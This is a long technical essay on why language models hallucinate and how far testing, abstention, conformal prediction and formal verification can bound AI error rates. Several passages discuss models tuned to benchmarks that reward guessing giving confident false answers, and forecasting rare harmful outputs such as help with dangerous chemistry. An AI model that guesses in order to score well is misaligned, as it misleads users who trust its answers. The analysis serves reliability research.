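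The framework's weakness is that it counts a statement as true only if it belongs to the source distribution. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, any sentence absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination, even if it is correct. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes learning from patterns. A model that has learned to add will usually be right about sums it has never seen, so the theorem describes arithmetic badly, though it describes facts such as birthdays well because they follow no pattern.

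Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs may reduce hallucination while innovation continues. They tested the relationship between innovation and hallucination on models that predict each word from the few before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges did not accept as reviews. Models this simple are poor evidence about modern ones, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for those.

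### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, made no use of probabilities. Their theorem covers every computable model, which means every model that a computer can run. They assume a function that assigns one correct answer to each input, and they count any other output as a hallucination. The proof adapts an argument that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number the models, number the possible inputs, and write every model's answers in a table. Then define the correct answer to each input as the opposite of the answer on the diagonal:

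| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | no |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Model 0 is wrong on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on down an infinite list. If an answer can be any string of text, there is always a string that differs from any finite list of answers, so one can choose the correct answer to input *i* to differ from the answers of all models from 0 to *i*. Each model is then wrong on infinitely many inputs. (Mohsin and colleagues print a version of this second step that does not work. It picks the model to contradict by the remainder of *k* divided by *k* + 1, which is always *k*, so it contradicts each model only once.)

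Larger models, more data and better prompts do not avoid this result, because the improved model is also on the list of models the proof covers. But the proof defines the correct answers only to contradict those models. The theorem does not show that a model will err on questions people would ask, and it gives no error rate.

Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems that exceed the models' computing power. For example, writing out every string of *n* letters that uses only A and B takes time proportional to 2ⁿ, and there are over a billion such strings when *n* is 30. For some other problems, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. A model can say it is unable to comply with such requests, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth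 from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

They nevertheless conclude, as a direct corollary, that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without aids such as guardrails or human control. This does not follow from the theorem, though it may be sound policy. The same argument applies to every computer program, including an autopilot, since there is always some function that the program fails to compute. Engineers can rely on an autopilot because they have specified the function it must compute and checked the autopilot against that specification.

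### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

A model can make errors on infinitely many inputs and still rarely make one, because those inputs can be very unlikely to come up. If you toss a coin until it lands heads, for example, infinitely many outcomes take more than 20 tosses, but their total probability is about one in a million. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) used this fact to answer the diagonal argument. They proved that, with enough good training data, the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as desired, even though infinitely many inputs still cause it.

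The proof by Suzuki and colleagues uses a program that stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty reply to any other question. Once the data are large enough, nearly every question that users ask is already stored. The amount of data required can be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without assumptions about the structure of language, and they do not recommend using the program. They argue that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm rather than the limit established by the diagonal argument.

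This reply is convincing, but only if the training answers are all acceptable and the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. Both conditions are strong, and Bowen Xu, who did not co-write the 2024 paper, rejects the second in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Xu calls it a closed-world assumption and argues that a system meant for the real world must cope with situations its past experience doesn't cover. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, but is then slaughtered.

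Bowen Xu also disputes the definition behind the diagonal argument. Xu argues that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them. Xu adds that most questions have several acceptable answers and that "I don't know" should not count as an error. The essay limits "hallucination" to false memorisation, which developers can in principle correct, and false generalisation, which Xu considers inevitable in an open world. This last claim rests on a philosophical argument about induction, not a theorem. The argument shows that no finite body of experience can guarantee correct answers in all future cases, but not that errors will occur at any particular rate. In military use, though, an opponent has every reason to create situations unlike those in the training data, so Suzuki and colleagues' second condition would be especially hard to meet.

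### Learning a language from examples

Another line of theory studies new statements that do follow a pattern. It began in 2024, when Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a game called language generation in the limit. A language in this game is any infinite set of strings, such as the even numbers. The algorithm starts with a collection of possible languages. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, the algorithm must output one that the adversary has not revealed. An output outside the chosen language counts as an error. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors.

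Such an algorithm produces unseen strings at every step and yet eventually stops making mistakes. This does not contradict Das and Srivastava, who assume that the data give no clue about which unseen statements are true, whereas the known collection of languages provides clues. The guarantee is still weak, because it sets no deadline for the errors to stop. The original algorithm could also succeed while producing only a vanishing fraction of the language.

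In July 2026, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang studied how rare errors can become if they are allowed to continue forever, in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. They found that for any rate above 0 and up to 1, there is an uncountable collection (one too large to number) for which an algorithm can achieve that long-run error rate but no algorithm can achieve a lower one. For one such collection, for example, an algorithm can keep its errors down to 30% of steps, but none can reach 29%. For another, the errors never end but become so sparse that their long-run rate is 0. There is also a collection for which the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

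The hierarchy shows that an unavoidable error rate can take any value, but it has little relevance to existing models. Computer programs can be numbered, so the languages that programs can define form a countable collection, and a model need make only finitely many errors on such a collection. The hierarchy appears only in collections that include languages no program can define.

### What "I don't know" costs

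A model can still avoid false answers by abstaining under all of these theorems. The database with a calculator described earlier does this, but it is useless for most purposes. Bowen Xu points out that a system that has been told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to work out 1 × 2, even though that answer is not in its records.

For some kinds of question, it can be proved that a program that always finishes and never errs must abstain on some questions that have a correct answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considered systems that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" to questions about formal mathematics. Given a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be proved, some can be refuted, and some can be neither. No program that always finishes can say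 "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain or give either answer on the rest. If such a program existed, its "yes" answers would form a computable set that contains every provable statement and no refutable one, and a classical theorem rules out any such set.

A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. If it may run forever, it can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer when it finds either. It will then answer every provable or refutable statement correctly, but it will never reply to the others, even to abstain. For simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can answer everything correctly. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case in formal domains and does not estimate how often a language model hallucinates.

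The trade-off is easier to see with ordinary facts. In the birthday example, a model that abstained on every person absent from its data would avoid getting 20% of the questions wrong, but would leave that 20% unanswered. It is hard to know which questions those are. Statistical methods can help to decide when a model should abstain, and some come with guarantees, but developers must first want a model that abstains.

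### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from abstaining. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Even a random date offered as someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to score well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

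They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the instructions and penalising each wrong answer by *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. If *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering. At 80% it loses a point, and with a random birthday it loses almost nine.

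The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On the SimpleQA figures given earlier, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 per 100 questions if only right answers count. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, the scores are −651 and −212, and a program that always abstained would beat both with a score of 0. The comparison is a little unfair because the models' prompts didn't mention the penalty. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the confidence target openly, so that one model can adjust its behaviour to different targets.

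Better scoring would not remove every error. A model that consistently gives a false answer with high confidence will still give it under this rule. The rule is only as reliable as the model's estimate of its chance of being right. That estimate can be accurate even if the model is not calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which concerns how often it generates each statement. For example, a model can correctly assign a date a 1 in 365 chance of being right and therefore never state it.

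### Measured rates in 2026

Developers now report abstentions and errors separately. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for the earlier 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic graded answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The model had no web search or other tools. On 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions written by people, it was correct on 60.1% and uncertain on 12.9%, which leaves 27% incorrect. The main measure was the net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which comes to about 33.

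Newer models do not always score better on this measure. Anthropic reports in the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis compares different companies' models on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining, so a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer has a rate close to 0%. The net score runs from −100 to 100, with no penalty for abstaining. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

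When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43. The error rates that critics still quote for GPT-4 and its contemporaries are therefore out of date, as is o4-mini's 75% error rate.

Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If its net score of 43 is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it was wrong on about 24% and gave no definite answer on about 9%. In that case, it gave a false answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard, at 1%. It has only about a billion weights, too few to store much knowledge, so it must have achieved this mainly by abstaining.

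On the leaderboard for late 2026, which uses version 1.1 of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, so it can be wrong on at most 21% of questions. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 share the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. Each of the two Gemini models therefore gives wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. That is far below the rates of a year earlier, but it applies only to short factual questions of this difficulty. A model that summarises reports or identifies objects in images may err much more or much less often.

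## What testing and abstention can guarantee

Testers measured the 4% error rate of the Gemini 4 models on one set of questions. A safety engineer usually needs an upper limit on the error rate in future use, even when a test produced no errors.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of all other uses. The probability that *n* tests all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention accepts a 5% risk of being misled by luck, so the upper limit is the value of *p* at which a run without failures would happen only 5% of the time:

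(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A model that answers 1,000 questions without an error has an error rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million tests without a failure, and 99% confidence takes about 4.6 million. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests to support the one-in-a-million claim at 95% confidence.

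The 95% figure describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular system is good enough. If a system is worse than the limit, a tester who follows the procedure will pass it at most 5% of the time.

Testing also requires deciding whether each output is correct. A program can do this for arithmetic. If a person needs one minute to check each summary, checking three million takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

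### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft makers need far lower failure rates than one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, it would fail once every ten billion hours on average, so running one copy until it failed would take over a million years, and running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

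Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would bring the program to the required reliability, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

These times depend on how often the system acts. The flight computer handles ten inputs a second. A system that handles one input a day, but that testers can run at ten inputs a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing to show the same reliability. Butler and Finelli thought this optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers must also check the answers. The rate still matters for a language model that makes a few recommendations a day, since it has far fewer chances to fail than an autopilot.

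Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude from a period without failures. If the tester has no prior opinion about the failure rate, then after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

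A tester who already has good reasons for confidence, such as a simple design based on a well-understood theory, can claim more than the tests alone would support. But nearly all of the confidence then has to come from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The tester must already believe in roughly those odds before testing begins. Engineers do not yet have a theory of large neural networks that would justify such a belief.

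*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most demanding safety functions, but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

Very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers knew this because many switches had been running for a long time. Testing cannot provide the same knowledge before anyone uses the system.

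### The record of driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

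Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would take 161 million miles. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that the cars were safe before they went on sale.

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Going by the published differences, Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and about 3 serious ones where they would have had about 58. Luck cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The evidence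 also built up faster than one would expect from the 2016 figures, because an 82% reduction can be detected in far fewer miles than a 20% reduction.

Waymo made this comparison itself. It covers city streets but not freeways, in places with little snow, and depends on estimates of how many human crashes go unreported. IIHS, a road safety institute, made an independent check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It reviewed crash reports filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for people. The mileage data still came from Waymo. Other companies do not release theirs, and no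 rule requires them to.

It is not yet known whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Zipper (2026) reported in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Two fatal crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. The American average, about one death per 80 million miles (1.25 per 100 million), is well inside that range. Waymo's director of safety research agrees that the mileage is too low for conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that about 2 billion miles are needed.

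The figures also reflect the work of remote staff, who help the cars when they get stuck. Cummings wrote on LinkedIn that a safety claim means little without information about that help. With these reservations, the cars have a measured safety record, even though they run on a system built on neural networks. That record was built up after release, as the cars repeated an ordinary task hundreds of millions of times on public roads, where people notice and report crashes.

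### When the calculation stops applying

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. This was a common-cause failure across a whole fleet, so the stops were not independent. Millions of miles driven with working traffic lights are very weak evidence of how the cars will behave without them.

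The tests must also resemble later use. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses under test conditions, and no kind of input is more than *k* times as common in use as it was in the tests. The failure rate in use can then be at most *k* times the rate in testing, or one in 1,000 if *k* is 1,000. If some inputs in use never occurred in testing, *k* has no upper limit, and the tests provide no bound on the failure rate.

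A model may misread only one image in a million, but an opponent who finds such an image can show it to the model every time. The failure rate is then 100%, even though the three million clean tests were accurate about random images. Opponents can also create situations that no designer considered. Cummings describes how the US Air Force lost an MQ-9 drone in 2023 after a Russian jet flew very close, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and its supervisors could not react in time because of the connection delay.

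Cummings (2026) argues that developers of AI weapons need real test ranges, because relying on simulation alone could lead to catastrophic oversights. Some of the ways self-driving cars fail appeared only on real roads. This is a good reason to build ranges, since a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it. But a range can't produce a statistical sample of what an enemy will do in a future war, so range tests are better for finding failures than for showing how rare they are.

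Earlier test results may no longer apply after a system is updated. Koopman suggests in Zipper's article that companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had been driving past stopped school buses, and Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have been responsible. Waymo did not address that suggestion directly, but said that every major update goes through testing and review.

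A full reset may be too strict if the change is small and the earlier evidence was good. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers cannot simply assume this, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and only a long run without failures shows that it did not. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list describes later calculations that allow for a change in the car or its use. Even with these calculations, strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence the evidence justified beforehand. Language model developers may release several versions a year, and a newer version can also be slightly less reliable, as Claude Mythos 5.1 was on factual questions.

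### Errors over many steps

A test of single answers also says little about long tasks. If an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions by itself, gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the task, then it completes 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To complete 100 steps 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

This calculation can be too pessimistic. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Errors may also cluster in a few tasks. An agent that fails at every step of one task in a hundred and never errs on the others has an average accuracy of 99% per step, and it completes 99% of its tasks. Only tests of whole tasks can show which of these cases applies.

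Researchers have therefore begun to measure agents in more detail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, each from 0 to 1. To score consistency, testers run the same task several times and calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs scores 0, and one that succeeds in nine out of ten scores 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score is only meaningful alongside a measure of accuracy.

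To measure robustness, testers compare, among other things, the agent's accuracy with and without deliberately introduced faults, such as a broken tool. Predictability is the chance that the agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. For safety, testers write down constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, and count how many tasks the agent completes without breaking any. They also weight violations by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The researchers applied their measures to 14 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

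A scale that ends at 1 may understate the worst outcomes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost one dollar each and the other costs a million dollars. The average cost is about $1,001, but a tester who observes 300 failures has a 74% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones and concluding that a failure costs a dollar. The review also recommends checking every action an agent takes, because it can reach the right result after doing something dangerous. For agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory, the review recommends also assessing whether the system can recover from an error and whether people can keep control of it.

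### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures to occur by chance. One method, importance sampling, oversamples the inputs likely to cause failures and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a certain word appears in one prompt in a million, and a model fails on 20% of the prompts that contain it and on no others. Random testing would find about one failure in every five million prompts. A tester who suspects the word can instead try 1,000 prompts that contain it, observe about 200 failures, and multiply 20% by one in a million to get a failure rate of one in five million.

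This works only for triggers that the tester, or a search program, has found. If a word they missed causes failures ten times as often, the estimate is far too low, and the tester can't tell from the results.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) by estimating how often small models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular rare word as their next output. They found the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model about four billion times. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once in a random sample.

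Some of the methods searched for inputs that made the rare word likely and used importance sampling. The others recorded the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs, fitted a probability distribution to them, and calculated how much of it lay beyond the point at which the model would output the word. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But the experiment required an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for a model in public use. It also tested for a word that a program could recognise immediately, and falsehoods are much harder to recognise.

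Erik Jones and colleagues studied full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may give a harmful answer to the same question once in a thousand attempts, so a single attempt usually misses it. They therefore estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each of a modest number of test questions, and used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more questions than they had tried. The prediction relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes how the highest value tends to grow as the sample grows. Engineers use it to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

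The forecasts covered behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and they held for up to about a thousand times as many questions as the test contained. Most were within a factor of ten of the values the researchers later measured. Such forecasts are useful for judging whether a problem will appear after release, but they are not upper limits, because they assume that the pattern in the tail continues and that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers did.

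### Abstaining with a guarantee

These methods estimate how often a system fails. Conformal prediction instead adjusts the system until its failures stay within a chosen budget. Applied to a language model, it can set the confidence below which the model should abstain. With a budget of 10% and 99 example questions, it works as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions of the kind the system will face, together with the model's answers and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each. People mark every answer right or wrong. These examples are the calibration set.
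2. Give each example a threshold, which is the lowest setting that would have prevented a wrong answer. For a right answer this is 0. For a wrong answer it is the answer's own confidence score.
3. Sort the 99 thresholds from smallest to largest and take number (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th.
4. In use, let the model answer only when its confidence is above that value.

Suppose the model was wrong on 24 of the 99 questions. Then 75 thresholds are 0, and the other 24 are the confidence scores of the wrong answers. The 90th smallest threshold is the score of the tenth most confident wrong answer, because nine thresholds are higher. If that score is 0.83, the system abstains whenever the model's confidence is 0.83 or lower.

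The proof relies on the next question having a threshold too, although nobody knows it yet. If that question comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. So there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90, in which case a setting of 0.83 is high enough to prevent a wrong answer. Tied thresholds can only improve the odds. The extra 1 in the third step accounts for the new question.

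This argument does not depend on how the model works or on whether its confidence scores mean anything. The scores could come from semantic entropy, a probe or the model's own statement. Bad scores do not break the guarantee, but they make the system abstain more often. If a model is very confident in many of its consistent errors, the threshold is so high that the system abstains on most questions, including many it would have answered correctly.

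The 10% is a share of all questions, not of the answers that users receive. If 45 of the 75 right answers scored above 0.83, the system would answer 54 of the calibration questions and get nine of those, or 17%, wrong. A system that answered only one question in five could get half of its answers wrong and still stay within the 10% limit.

Very small budgets need very large calibration sets. With *n* examples, the smallest budget the method can meet without abstaining on everything is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1% for 99 examples. For a budget of one wrong answer in a million, people would have to mark 999,999 answers. Conformal prediction therefore has much the same limit as the 3/*n* rule.

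### How much the filter throws away

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so refusing the whole answer discards the true ones too. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto split each answer into separate claims and scored each claim. They set the threshold for each calibration example to the lowest value that would have removed every false claim from the answer. The rest of the method stayed the same, and it guaranteed that, with the chosen probability, all the remaining claims would be correct.

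They tested this with GPT-4 on biographies, general questions and mathematics problems. They could guarantee that 80% to 90% of the shortened answers were correct while keeping most of the original content. This was an advance in 2024, but an answer with every claim removed also counts as correct, so the guarantee does not ensure that answers are useful. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès pointed out later that year that imperfect scores lead the filter to delete many accurate and valuable claims. Their version keeps more of these claims by accepting a weaker guarantee for answers that would otherwise lose too many.

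Deleting claims one by one can break a chain of reasoning, because a later step may depend on an earlier one that the filter has removed. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore recorded which claims depend on which others, and kept a claim only together with the steps that support it. On mathematics problems they reached 90% correctness under this stricter definition and still kept at least 80% of the claims. About one answer in ten could still contain an error, which may be acceptable for a study aid but is many orders of magnitude above the error rate aircraft makers demand.

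### An average over cases

The guarantee holds only on average, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of input. Suppose 90% of questions are easy, and the system gets 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, so the guarantee holds, but a user who asks only hard questions will get a wrong answer more than half the time. In an image recognition system, the hard cases might be ambulances, if the calibration set contained thousands of trucks and only a few ambulances.

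Developers can calibrate each group separately, so that the 10% holds for ambulances as well as trucks. To do this, they need enough labelled examples of each group and have to think of the groups in advance. But Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

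The 10% figure is also an average over calibration sets, since another 99 questions would have produced a different threshold. For most sets of this size, the true error rate is fairly close to 10%, but for about 6% of them it is above 15%. With 999 questions, the variation is about a third as large.

Finally, conformal prediction requires future cases to resemble the calibration set, and when they don't, it fails for the same reasons as ordinary testing. If an opponent chose the next question, or if the questions have changed since calibration, the next question is no longer equally likely to hold any rank. Updating the model also invalidates the old threshold. Recalibrating for a 10% budget takes only another hundred or so labelled answers, far fewer than the millions of tests needed to show a very low failure rate. But in a new conflict, people may not learn which answers were right until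 long after the system has acted on them.

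## Proving properties of the network itself

Unlike testing and conformal prediction, formal verification also covers an input that an enemy has picked, provided that the input belongs to the stated set. For a neural network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of acceptable outputs, a proof establishes that

*f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

For an image classifier, *X* might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a truck by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in each colour of each pixel. *Y* might contain all outputs that give "truck" the highest score. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and each can take up to five values within those limits. *X* therefore contains up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures, too many to test one by one.

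A verifier, the program that tries to prove the property, usually searches for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Otherwise it either finds a counterexample, which gives the developers a specific error to fix, or stops without an answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple function to the result. A widely used function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. So ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Take two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1, and the output

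*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

Suppose the specification requires *y* ≤ 1.5. The method that needs the least computation tracks only the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the property, because the method treats the two terms as independent. They can't both be 1, since one requires *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 and the other requires the opposite.

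Splitting the problem into cases gives a better bound:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, then ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) is 0, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
- If *x*₁ < *x*₂, then ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) is 0, so *y* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so *y* ≤ 1 always holds, and the network meets its specification.

This is difficult because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so each added unit can double the number of cases. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many combinations never occur, just as the two terms above are never both positive, and a good verifier rules out many others without checking each one.

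Verifiers can also put off splitting by using better bounds. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. If *z* stands for *x*₁ − *x*₂, then

*y* ≤ (*z* + 1)/2 + (−*z* + 1)/2 = 1.

The *z* cancels, which proves *y* ≤ 1 without splitting into cases. In deep networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function often add up until the bound is too loose to prove the property, and the verifier has to split into cases anyway.

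### Collision avoidance in 2017

Until 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, for example ones with 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 hidden units from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the prototype's 45 networks takes five numbers describing two aircraft, such as their speeds, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong right".

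For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead in certain positions. Proving one version of this property took just under eight hours for all 42. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. The verifier needed about 1.5 million splits for this property, far fewer than 2 × 10⁹⁰. In another case it found a counterexample, an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

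Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any 3-SAT puzzle, which means determining whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions. The proof turns any such puzzle into a network and a property, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every puzzle quickly. No known algorithm can do that, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Verifiers can still succeed on particular networks, such as the collision-avoidance networks.

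### What verifiers could prove by 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the edition held in July 2026. Its main track contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with an average time limit of about 2.4 minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit was 116 seconds for problems on the ACAS Xu networks, where some proofs had originally taken days.

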